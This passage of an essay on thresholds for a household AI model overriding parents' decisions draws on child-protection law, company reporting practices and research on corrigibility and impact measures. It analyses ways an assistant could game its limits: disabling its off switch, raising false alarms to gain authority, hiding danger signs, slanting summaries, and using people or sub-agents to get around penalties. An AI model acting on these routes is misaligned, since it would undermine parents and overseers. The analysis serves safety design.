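The authority had some reason to worry. R's pediatrician had been concerned about missed appointments and weight loss, and the judge did make a care order. But the case shows how a dispute about one decision can turn into a search for everything the parents have done wrong. Gollop and Pope conclude that courts should not adopt a harm threshold for medical treatment, because parents might be afraid to disagree with doctors. Wilkinson replies that the problem depends on how courts apply the threshold. Courts could ask whether refusing the treatment endangers the child, rather than whether her parents do. The trigger could be worded the same way. If it depends only on whether going without antibiotics would seriously harm the girl, a year of notes about her parents' other failings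 is much less useful.

A designer could also try to make the assistant indifferent to the trigger. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) studies a correction to an agent's score that is meant to make the agent indifferent to a button press. For the family's assistant, the correction would cancel whatever it stood to gain from its new powers. In one of the paper's examples, the agent makes cars. If pressing or disabling the button takes substantial physical resources, an indifferent agent will use them to make cars instead, so even a modest obstacle may be enough to protect the button.

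The correction fails if the agent's ordinary goal gives it another reason to press or disable the button. Suppose a visit from a social worker would shock the father into coming home earlier, which would be good for the girl. That benefit doesn't come from the assistant's new powers, so the correction might not cancel it. An assistant that really was indifferent would also have no reason to report real danger, so it would need a separate duty to do so.

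Bringing in an outsider can create the opposite incentive. If the trigger hands the family's decisions to a social worker, the assistant loses whatever it could have gained by steering the parents, so it might keep quiet about an injury it thinks it can deal with itself. If it misjudged the injury, its silence would be worse than a false alarm.

### What the assistant may do once the trigger fires

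Suppose the girl has a severe asthma attack one night and her parents decide to wait until morning to get help. This meets the serious-harm trigger, so the assistant calls an ambulance. Few people would object to that. But the assistant could also reduce the risk of another attack by canceling her visits to a grandfather who smokes, or by enrolling her at a school with a full-time nurse. A rule about when the assistant may override the parents doesn't determine whether it may take these preventive steps.

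A proposal for English courts faces the same question. Auckland and Goold (2019), in *Parental rights, best interests and significant harms*, argue that judges can now overrule parents too easily in disputes about a child's medical treatment. They propose a test with two stages:

1. Parents choose among the available medical options unless their decision carries a "serious risk of significant harm" to the child.
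2. If it does, the court gains authority to intervene, and it then decides according to the child's best interests.

The second stage makes sense because a harm test can rule out what the parents want without showing what should happen instead. If three treatments would all prevent the harm, the court still has to choose one, and it would be strange not to choose the best. The proposal has not become law. The Court of Appeal rejected a harm threshold in 2017 in the case of Charlie Gard, a seriously ill child whose parents wanted to try an experimental treatment. Archard and colleagues add that in 2023 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no compelling reason for such a change.

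In the second stage, an assistant is again told to maximize the child's welfare. This matters less in court, because the judge is settling a particular dispute about treatment and has no reason to consider the child's bedtime. An assistant that switched to best interests after the asthma attack would have no such boundary unless someone wrote one into its instructions. Without one, the two-stage test would limit how often the assistant can take over, but not how many decisions it takes over each time. The test would also give the assistant more incentive to raise false alarms, since the second stage is where it gets its 12.5 points a year.

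R's case shows how far the consequences of one disputed decision can spread, since a disagreement that began with antibiotics became a question of where she would live. The local authority obtained a temporary care order in an urgent telephone hearing. By the final hearing six months later, R was settled in a residential home, and the authority wanted her to stay there indefinitely and see her mother once a month. The outcome was much more generous than that. The authority agreed to pay for therapy for the mother, and everyone could work toward R's return home within two years of the therapy starting.

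Wilkinson cites an argument by the legal scholar Rachel Taylor that helps explain why English law uses two tests. Taylor says courts require significant harm when a local authority wants ongoing power over a child's life, but can settle a specific question by asking what is best for the child. Wilkinson thinks it is ethically inconsistent to overrule parents more readily on medical treatment than on schooling or diet. Taylor's distinction is still useful for a household assistant, because deciding once that the girl needs an ambulance threatens her parents' authority much less than having a standing right to make decisions about her health.

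### Four limits and what they cost

A family could limit the trigger in four ways. Each would make the assistant safer for the parents but would also delay or prevent some rescues. The table applies made-up failure rates to the earlier example, in which perfect knowledge and immediate help are worth 10 points.

| Limit | What goes wrong when the danger is real | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else decides whether the trigger has fired | Help comes late, so a rescue is worth 800 instead of 1,000 | 2 |
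| The family fixes the sources of evidence in advance | The sources miss three dangers in ten | 3 |
| The assistant's powers cover only the harm at hand | In one case in ten, the assistant may not do what would help | 1 |
| The assistant's authority expires | In one case in twenty, it runs out before the assistant can help | 0.5 |

The parents could name an aunt or a doctor to decide whether the trigger has fired. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of deleting a file. Having to type out a command prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the file, whereas a secret password helps with both. If the assistant judges for itself whether the girl is in danger, the trigger is like the typed command. Requiring the aunt's agreement is more like the password, though a weak one if everything she knows about the case comes from the assistant.

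An asthma attack may not leave time to ask the aunt first. The *Children Act 1989* lets the police act before a court does in urgent cases. An officer with reasonable cause to believe that a child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm may take her somewhere safe, but must tell the parents as soon as is reasonably practicable. Another officer then looks into the case, and the police can't keep the child for more than 72 hours. The assistant could similarly call an ambulance at once and let the aunt review the call afterwards, since an unnecessary ambulance does far less lasting damage than an unnecessary change of school.

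**The evidence is fixed in advance.** The family could agree that only certain signs may set off the trigger, such as the smoke alarm, a message from the school nurse, or a request for help from the girl. Everitt and colleagues say there is a response incentive on a variable when every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. The assistant should have a response incentive on signs of danger, so that it acts when they appear, but no control incentive, so that it gains nothing by producing or hiding them. A smoke alarm that the assistant can't operate fits this description well. The girl's request for help fits it less well, because the assistant talks to her every day and could encourage her to make one. But leaving her request off the list would be a serious mistake, since she may be the only person who knows something is wrong.

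**The powers cover only the immediate harm.** The assistant could call the ambulance and give the paramedics her medical history, but it couldn't cancel visits to her grandfather, even if his smoking caused the attack and she might have another. English emergency law is somewhat more flexible. An emergency protection order gives the local authority parental responsibility for the child, but the authority may do only what is "reasonably required to safeguard or promote" her welfare, given how long the order lasts. If it has removed her, it must return her once that appears safe. In effect, this is already a two-stage test. Harm permits the authority to intervene, and welfare then guides what it does, though the order's short duration limits how much it can do.

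An emergency protection order expires after at most eight days. A court can extend it only once, by up to seven more days, and only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. An assistant with the same limit could gain only about half a point from deciding family matters, so a false alarm that loses the girl 50 points would never be worthwhile. But some dangers last longer than fifteen days. If a parent's drinking puts her at risk for months, somebody else has to take over before the assistant's authority runs out.

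If the four kinds of failure are independent, a family that adopted all four limits would keep 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 800, or about 4.8 of the 10 points. Some parents will think this gives up too much protection, although they would have had none of it without the assistant. Expiry seems to be the best trade-off, since it gives up only half a point here and removes most of the reason to raise false alarms. Fixing the evidence loses the most protection, but it is the only limit that makes the kitchen camera useless for setting off the trigger.

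## Where the harm line is drawn and how it moves

All four limits require somebody to decide what counts as serious harm. If the assistant decides, the line depends on its interpretation of the term, which could change even if nobody edits the rule. Ethicists, judges and technology companies have all tried to draw such a line, and some of those lines have moved.

### Eight conditions for overriding parents

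Diekema's harm threshold requires much more than serious harm. It has eight conditions, and all of them must hold before the state may force a treatment on a child against the parents' wishes. The table gives rough judgments of whether each condition holds for two things the assistant might do about the girl's asthma.

| Condition | Call an ambulance during an attack that the parents want to wait out | Cancel visits to the grandfather who smokes |
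|---|---|---|
| The parents' choice carries a significant risk of serious harm | Yes | Perhaps |
| The harm is imminent | Yes | No |
| The intervention is necessary to prevent it | Yes | Doubtful |
| The intervention has proven benefits | Yes | Probably |
| It does clearly more good than harm | Yes | Unclear, since she would lose time with him |
| No less intrusive option would work | Yes | No, he could smoke outside |
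| The same rule would apply in all similar cases | Yes | Doubtful |
| Most parents would find it reasonable | Yes | Probably not |

If the harm isn't imminent, Diekema wants the state to hold off and keep talking to the parents. An assistant that followed this advice would tell them how smoke affects asthmatic children and let them decide about the visits.

The conditions also limit how far an intervention goes. Suppose a child has a deep, dirty wound and no protection against tetanus. Diekema thinks the state could be justified in giving a tetanus shot over the parents' objections, but not in adding a chicken pox vaccine at the same time. This allows less intervention than the two-stage test, which switches to the child's best interests once there is a risk of serious harm.

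People can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it meets the conditions. Colin Newmark, a young boy in Delaware, had cancer, and chemotherapy gave him less than a 40% chance of survival. His parents refused it, which raised his chance of death from about 60% to 100%. The state's highest court let the refusal stand because the treatment itself was so dangerous. Diekema accepts that others could weigh those numbers differently.

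Courts and doctors would normally argue over such points with the parents present. An assistant that interprets the line itself would answer all eight questions alone. If it wrongly answered yes half the time on each question, and its mistakes were independent, only one unjustified override in 256 would pass all eight. But an assistant that overestimates the danger of smoke will probably also overestimate the urgency, how much good canceling the visits would do, and how many parents would agree. If the eight questions involve only three separate judgments, the same error rate would let through one unjustified override in eight. The last condition is the easiest to check without the assistant, because someone could ask other parents about the case.

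### Whether harm is any clearer than best interests

Birchley (2016) argues in *Harm is all you need?* that harm is as indeterminate as best interests, and uses English child-protection law as evidence. Under section 31 of the Children Act 1989, a care order requires significant harm that comes either from care below what it would be reasonable to expect of a parent or from the child being beyond parental control. The Act defines harm as ill-treatment or the impairment of health or development. To decide whether an impairment is significant, the court compares the child with "a similar child".

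Birchley describes four cases with nearly the same facts. Childless couples of African origin living in Britain went to African clinics for unconventional fertility treatment and came back with babies they believed were their own. DNA tests showed that none of the women was the baby's mother. The couples apparently took exemplary care of the babies. In one case, the judge found that the boy was at risk of harm from growing up with a false story about his birth and from discovering the truth, and permanently removed him from the couple. In two of the others, according to press reports that Birchley cites, the couples kept the babies.

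Birchley also argues that "harm" sounds like blame. English judges generally avoid the word when they authorize a blood transfusion against the wishes of religious parents, and rule on the child's best interests instead. He expects that if harm were the only ground for stepping in, people would start to describe other concerns as harms.

An assistant could easily do the same. The English definition of development covers intellectual and social development, so the assistant could describe easy math as impairing the girl's intellectual development and the loss of friends as impairing her social development. Both schools would then count as harmful. The assistant would still have to show that the harm was significant, but that depends on which children it treats as similar to her. She is doing fine at math compared with other eight-year-olds in general, but she may be falling behind those who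 find their math too easy and have moved to a harder class.

McDougall (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the normative basis of the harm threshold*, accepts that harm is indeterminate but replies that advocates of the threshold still have strong moral arguments for it. Diekema similarly argues that the main problem with best interests is that it is the wrong standard, because parents are entitled to make many choices that aren't the best ones. This is a good defense of the threshold as a principle, but it is less helpful for an assistant that has to interpret the threshold, since a moral case for leaving most decisions to parents doesn't settle which decisions those are. A judge who reads "harm" too broadly has to give reasons and can be overruled on appeal. An assistant that also has a mandate to maximize the child's welfare gains from a broad reading, and the parents might never learn how it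 interpreted the word.

Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, argues that harm can't be more indeterminate than best interests. Working out a child's best interests requires weighing both harms and benefits, so it involves any vagueness about harm as well as the vagueness about benefits. It seems right that best interests include both, but it can be obvious which of two options is better and still unclear whether the worse one does serious harm. For example, nearly everyone would agree that an eight-year-old should be asleep before midnight on a school night, but it is much harder to say whether a year of late nights does serious harm.

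### Good enough compared with what?

Saunders's main objection to Diekema is that harm is the wrong threshold. Suppose parents move to another town for work and their child has to leave her school and friends. She may be significantly worse off than before, and worse off than if they had stayed, so the move harms her. But nobody should interfere if she still has a good life. Parents can also fail a child badly without making her any worse off. Saunders therefore proposes a threshold of "good enough" parenting.

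Asking whether the parents' choice is good enough suits the school decision well. The girl loses her friends if she moves and is bored if she stays, so an assistant looking for harm could find some at either school. An assistant using the good-enough test could accept either school and not pursue the matter further.

Saunders leaves open whether "good enough" should be the same for every child or should depend on the best option available. The second version would be risky with a capable assistant. Suppose "good enough" means at least 70% of the best life anyone could arrange for the girl. Her present school scores 60 and the best alternative scores 68, so her parents' choice is 88% of the best and passes. If a better assistant then devises a plan that scores 90, the same choice is only 67% of the best and fails, although nothing in her life has changed.

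Other versions of the threshold have the same weakness. If most families used assistants that spotted asthma early, a court might come to expect early detection from any reasonable parent. Diekema would ask whether the parents' decision makes serious harm significantly more likely than other options would. The bus ride could seem significant by that test because it doubles the girl's yearly chance of a serious injury, even though the doubled risk is only 2 in 100,000. A trigger for a household should therefore require a fixed minimum risk, such as 1 in 100, however large the relative increase.

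### Three countries with similar verdicts

Neefjes compared court rulings from 1990 to mid-2022 on children's medical treatment. Judges in England and Wales mostly decide by the child's best interests, while judges in the Netherlands and Germany use harm thresholds. Across the three jurisdictions, courts authorized treatment in 30 of 32 cases where parents refused treatment meant to save a child's life, and in 12 of 14 cases where they refused other treatment. Neefjes concludes that introducing a harm threshold in England and Wales would be unlikely to give parents much more discretion or reduce the number of court cases.

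In both cases where parents successfully refused treatment that wasn't life-saving, the court used a harm threshold. A German court let deaf parents refuse a cochlear implant, a device that can provide a sense of hearing, for their youngest child. One reason was that learning to use it would keep the child away from home for many hours. Neefjes thinks a Dutch court might well have ruled the other way, because the Dutch threshold counts only harm to health. In the second case, a Dutch court did not order a kidney transplant for a child who was stable on dialysis. The main danger was heart disease in adulthood, so the child could decide later.

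The verdicts are probably similar under the harm threshold and the best-interests test because few people go to court unless the danger is grave, and both tests usually favor treating a child who would otherwise die. An assistant would apply its test to every decision in the home. Most of these decisions are minor, and for minor decisions a harm threshold leaves far more to the parents than a best-interests test does. A harm trigger could therefore protect parents' authority far better at home than it does in court, as long as the threshold stays where the family thinks it is.

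Neefjes found that in all eight English care-order cases about medical treatment, the judges accepted the medical evidence and found that the threshold had been crossed. In one of them, the parents wanted to tube-feed their child with blended ordinary food. There was no evidence that this was worse than commercial feed, but the judge chose the commercial feed because the treating doctor preferred it. Parents arguing with a household assistant might be at an even greater disadvantage, since they would have only their memories to set against months of its footage.

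The number of children under section 31 orders in England more than doubled between 2007 and 2017. Neefjes warns that many factors may have contributed, but the increase shows that a threshold in a statute doesn't keep the number of interventions steady.

### How many alarms would be false

Even if everybody agreed on the line, an assistant would often misjudge which side of it a family was on, because serious harm is rare. Suppose assistants check a million children, of whom 1% face serious harm. The check has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the children in danger. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of the safe ones. (These figures are invented.) Then:

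True alarms = 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

False alarms = 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

Only about 15% of the alarms are real, and the check still misses 1,000 children.

An assistant might act on all of them anyway. With the stakes used earlier, where the girl gains 1,000 points from a rescue and loses 50 from a needless intervention, intervening is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 4.8%. An alarm that is right 15% of the time is well above that threshold, so the assistant would intervene in five or six safe families for every child it helped. This calculation leaves out a false alarm's effect on the parents. If the total harm to the family from a false alarm were more than about 182 points, the assistant should wait for better evidence.

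Frequent checks add up quickly. Suppose the assistant checks every day with a specificity of 99.9%, so that it wrongly flags a safe family on only one day in a thousand. Then:

Chance of at least one false alarm in a year = 1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 0.31

About 303,000 safe families would get at least one false alarm. Even if the daily check caught all 10,000 children in danger, their families would make up about 3% of those flagged that year, which is too few to justify intervening on an alarm alone. To limit false alarms to 5% of safe families a year, the check could wrongly flag each safe family only about once in 7,100 days.

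The 31% figure holds only if mistakes on different days are independent, which is unlikely. A check that wrongly flags a loud family as violent on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. Fewer families would then get false alarms, but some would get them repeatedly. These may well be families that differ from those the system was trained on. A designer couldn't simply copy the courts' approach to such differences, because English judges, Birchley found, have disagreed about whether a child's cultural background affects how serious a harm is.

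A second check can help a lot. If a reviewer were as accurate as the first check and made independent mistakes, 8,100 true alarms and 2,475 false ones would remain, so about three in four would be real. But the reviewer would also dismiss the alarms for 900 children who were in danger. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewer saw only what the assistant selected.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

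Companies that run chatbots already have to decide when a conversation is dangerous enough to report. In June 2025, one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

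OpenAI made its referral criteria more flexible before the shooting, apparently, and promised further changes afterward. In a letter to the Canadian government on February 26, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that in 2025 it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it then required for a referral. It had changed the criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. After the shooting, the company promised to keep strengthening the criteria and to review its automated systems' thresholds periodically. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when it had made the earlier change.

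OpenAI still describes the risk it looks for as imminent and credible, but its staff now need less evidence to conclude that a case qualifies. This may well be an improvement, since somebody planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. But the evidence needed to meet Diekema's requirement that harm be imminent could also be reduced without changing the wording, and a family that read only the rule wouldn't notice.

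Outsiders can't easily tell how well the new criteria work. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. One report it cites concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have separated a father from his son on the basis of an incomplete record. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't specified which figures it will include.

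### Alerts to parents

A company can also tell a teenager's parents instead of the police. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In July 2026 it said it would notify parents whose teenager had broken its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). In August it added eating disorders to the topics that trigger an alert, which already included suicide and self-harm.

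Meta started its own parent alerts in July for conversations that suggest suicide or self-harm. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that an AI system flags conversations and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. If a teenager's intent is unclear, Meta says it will "err on the side of caution", so it seems to prefer a false alarm to a missed case.

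*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports tests of OpenAI's alerts in which testers posed as teenagers in crisis. In one run, they sent 450 prompts from a 13-year-old's account linked to a parent. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. The parent received two alerts. An earlier run of 990 prompts also produced two, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. The testers then tried more than a dozen new accounts, in conversations of up to an hour, and got no alerts.

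OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. A representative told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that the delay gives the company time to check identities, so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. Once the accounts are linked, the company aims to send alerts within an hour. Common Sense Media answered that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and it stood by its findings.

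The two alerts from 450 prompts don't show that the system misses more than 99% of crises, because all the prompts came from one account, and a parent who has had one alert about self-harm may not need another for every message. The new accounts are better evidence of missed cases, though the linking delay may explain some of those. Common Sense Media suspects that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager's first call for help could go unnoticed. OpenAI has described work on recognizing risks that become clear only over time. A trigger that relies on history might raise fewer false alarms, but it needs a long record of what the child has said.

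ChatGPT also overreacted, offering a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none called for one. These were messages to the teenager, not alerts to a parent, but they show that a system can react too often in one area and too rarely in another, which moving a single threshold wouldn't fix.

Alerts like these generally give parents more power, because they inform parents and let them decide what to do next. A serious-harm trigger would reduce that power by letting the assistant act against their wishes. The difference matters most when a parent is the danger. One of the testers' fictional teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who said her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting him could make things worse, so the system would have to tell someone else.

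### Missed cases and false alarms

Missed cases seem to put much more pressure on companies than false alarms do. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the premier of British Columbia said such companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province has sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general has also asked for a change to Canada's criminal law, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). No false alarm appears to have had comparable consequences for OpenAI.

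One reason is that a missed case can become public, with victims known by name, while many false alarms stay private. Suppose the maker of a family assistant hears about nine in ten missed cases but only one in fifty false alarms. With the figures for the million children, it would hear about 900 missed cases and 990 false alarms. The two problems would seem about equally common, even though false alarms were almost fifty times as common. Since a missed case is usually far worse, the maker would probably loosen the trigger.

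Suppose it does, and the check now catches 95% of the children in danger but clears only 90% of the safe ones. It finds 500 more children in danger and raises 49,500 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra child found. With the same stakes as before, the change gains 500,000 points and loses 2,475,000. It would be a mistake even if the parents' interests counted for nothing, but the maker would see 500 rescued children and hear very little about the added false alarms.

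Legal challenges and customers exert some pressure in the other direction. Scottish campaigners went to court and stopped the information-sharing rules of the Named Person scheme. Parents can also cancel their subscription if their assistant wrongly sends the police to their door, so the maker of a family assistant could be more careful about false alarms than a company that refers strangers to the police. The maker could also be reluctant to report a parent who is dangerous, because that parent may be the one paying for the subscription.

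If a child has a 1% chance each year of facing serious harm, about five in six children will reach 18 without facing it, so most parents will never learn whether their assistant would have noticed, and their experience will do little to correct the line. The maker has data from all million children and will hear about the worst cases. It can change every assistant with one update, so the line in this girl's home may move because of something that happened to a child her parents have never heard of. Her parents would have more control if the maker had to state the trigger's error rates, tell them whenever an update changed the trigger, and let them refuse the change.

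## Comparison with impact measures

A designer who can't define "serious harm" could try to limit the assistant's influence without mentioning harm. In the example of the five family decisions, only the loss on each attempt limited the assistant, and that loss shrinks as the assistant gets better at avoiding arguments. An impact measure adds a loss that depends on how much change the assistant causes, whether or not it causes arguments.

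### A penalty for making a difference

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful AI to be safe even if its goal was badly chosen. They write its score as:

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, such as the girl's welfare, R is the amount of change the AI causes, and μ is the weight of the penalty. There is an upper limit on u but none on R, so success at the task can't make up for an enormous change.

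To calculate R, the designer needs a baseline world to compare with and a way to measure the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. One of their measures describes the world using millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world could hardly avoid changing some of them.

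Such a list still reflects somebody's view of what matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an example in which an AI's actions slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by mass moved, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. In a household, a new school and a new grocery delivery day are both changes, and somebody has to tell the assistant that the school matters more.

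The weight μ is also hard to set. A designer could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go from useless to dangerous in a single step, with no safe setting in between.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

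An agent that loses points for any change from the starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one grid environment, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person, and agents penalized this way took the sushi off the belt. A family assistant might similarly resist the parents' decision to change their child's school.

The **inaction-from-the-start** baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem but can reward undoing good work. An agent earned points for saving a vase from falling off the belt, then put it back to match the baseline, in which the vase breaks. An assistant could likewise earn its reward for finding the girl a place at a chess club, then let her membership lapse.

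The stepwise inaction baseline compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. Agents with this baseline avoided both problems, provided the comparison also included delayed effects.

But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the driving agent is not penalized for spilling coffee. Similarly, once the parents have stopped reading the school's emails, the girl would lose her place if the assistant did nothing, so the assistant is not penalized for losing it by sending the wrong form. This baseline gets worse as the family comes to depend more on the assistant.

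### Reachability and attainable utility

An obvious way to measure change is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. If it can't, however, the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every situation the agent might want to reach. The reachability of a situation is γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is a number such as 0.99. A situation that is out of reach for good scores 0. Then:

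Relative reachability penalty = average over all situations of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

In a grid where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the simpler measure let it shove the box permanently into a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) asks how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue and which serve only to measure its abilities. If Q_i is the best score it could get on auxiliary goal i, then:

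Penalty = Σ |Q_i(after the act) − Q_i(after doing nothing)|

AUP score = ordinary score − λ × Penalty / Σ Q_i(after doing nothing)

The weight λ plays the same part as μ. The division makes the penalty a share of what the agent could already do.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds, each with one tempting mistake, such as wedging a crate in a corner or disabling an off switch. An ordinary agent made the mistake in three of them. An agent with relative reachability and the inaction baseline disabled the off switch and put the vase back on the belt. The AUP agent avoided all five mistakes, even with as few as five random auxiliary goals. Turner later got good results in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules, but doesn't claim to have a method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

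AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch can do more than one that gets shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. When Turner and colleagues changed AUP to count only losses, the agent disabled the switch. A family has the same reason to count gains, because a password or a signature mostly adds to what the assistant can do.

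### A suggestion and a signature

Suppose a designer picks three auxiliary goals for the assistant: getting the family to eat more vegetables, filling the girl's afternoons with clubs, and moving her to a different doctor. The first goal depends on the parents listening to the assistant, and the other two require signed forms. The scores in this example are invented.

| Act | Vegetables | Clubs | Doctor | Total change | Share of 23 |
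|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Suggest a school | 10.2 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.9% |
| Gain signing authority | 10 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 43% |

The suggestion counts for a little because parents who have taken the assistant's advice once may be slightly readier to take it again.

In earlier examples, an even-handed summary of the two schools was worth 3.2 points to the girl, and standing authority to sign school forms was worth 2 points a year, or 20 over ten years. The penalty for the authority applies only once, when the assistant gains it. With any weight between about 46 and 368, the assistant therefore offers the summary and declines the authority. This wide range suggests that Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about the weight need not apply to every case.

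Influence creep is harder to stop. Fifty suggestions raise the vegetables score from 10 to 20, the same 10-point change as signing authority. A rule that forbids any single act above 5% would allow all fifty. AUP penalizes each suggestion, but the penalty shrinks as the assistant's abilities grow, because each 0.2-point increase is a smaller share of a larger total. The fifty shares add up to about 36%, compared with 43% if the whole change happened in one step. With a weight of 100, the total penalty is 36 points. If each suggestion gains the girl 1 point, the total gain is 50 points, so the assistant makes them all.

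A running total works better. If the family allows a total change of 20% of the original 23 points, the assistant reaches the limit after twenty-three suggestions. The total should add up the size of every change, whatever its direction, so that the assistant can't regain allowance by undoing something the family has come to like. The parents could renew the allowance every year, which would give them a regular occasion to ask how the assistant has used it.

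A running total for one family still leaves out the combined effect of many assistants. Armstrong and Levinstein note that several low-impact AIs can have a large impact together. If a hundred assistants each recommend the new school, the old one may lose so many good students that it drops its advanced math group, even though no single assistant changed much.

### Measuring the parents' options

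As Yang and colleagues argue, AUP can miss the parents' loss of influence because it tracks only what the assistant can do. For example, an assistant that already has signing authority gains no new ability when it starts to ignore the parents' wishes, so its AUP penalty for doing so could be close to zero.

The assistant could also get around a limit on its own abilities by using someone else's. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent might build a second program that the limit doesn't cover, or persuade a human to do what it wants. A family assistant talks to two people every day, and if the father signs any document it gives him, it has little need for the authority to sign documents itself.

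A penalty on the parents' lost empowerment would directly address the ignored wishes, but the total in bits can stay the same even when the parents lose a choice they had. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy the sushi and put a vase in its place without changing its own empowerment. An assistant could likewise take over the choice of school and give the parents a new choice between two clubs, leaving them with 1 bit of influence, the same as before.

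Relative reachability, calculated from the parents' position, seems to fit better. There are four outcomes to count: the present school, the new school, and the two clubs. The parents can no longer reach the present school, so the penalty is a quarter. The clubs don't offset this because the measure doesn't count gains.

This version would also register a slow loss of control, since reachability falls as the number of steps grows. With γ at 0.9, a decision that the parents can reverse in one step has a reachability of 0.9. If reversing it takes ten steps because they first have to recover passwords, write to the school and rebuild the pickup list, its reachability drops to 0.35. No experiment seems to have tested this in a setting like a household.

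The slanted summary leaves both schools open to the parents, so neither measure of their options would detect it. AUP might detect it indirectly, as growth in the assistant's ability to get the parents to agree. AUP might also limit how much the assistant watches the family, since footage that shows when the father is tired makes him easier to persuade. Turner and colleagues' agents had a full view of their grids from the start, so the results don't show whether AUP would limit watching. A designer would probably want to count both the assistant's gains in ability and the parents' loss of options.

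### Harm that the assistant causes

Impact measures penalize good and bad changes alike. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes penalizing only harm, which it defines as how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so an agent that considers only survival can't choose between them. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second would have survived untreated, so the second has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths per patient.

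In general, if U is the person's welfare:

Expected harm = average of max(0, U after the default action − U after the act)

Score = U − λ × harm

Applied to the school decision, with staying as the default, the move has a 0.3 chance of leaving the girl 20 points worse off and a 0.7 chance of leaving her 20 points better off. Then:

Expected harm = 0.3 × 20 = 6

Expected benefit = 0.7 × 20 = 14

The difference is again 8 points. An ordinary maximizer gives a point of harm the same weight as a point of missed benefit, so it chooses the move. When λ is above 1.33, the harm outweighs the gain and the assistant prefers the current school. This is a good reason for caution, but it protects the parents only if they also prefer to stay.

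The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it matters for the goal version of the trigger. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back about $100, though the return is very uncertain. Her assistant could make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that dislikes risk never makes this trade, and if it dislikes risk enough, it cancels her investment. It treats every possible loss as its own doing, including losses from the market. An assistant that dislikes causing harm never lowers her expected return. The goal version of the trigger resembles the risk-averse assistant, which is why it would object to the girl's bicycle.

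### Failing to help

If doing nothing is the default, doing nothing can never be harmful. Richens and colleagues accept this for a bystander who has no duty to treat a patient. The bystander fails to benefit the patient, which may still be wrong. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment, they choose treatment as the default, so failing to treat counts as harm.

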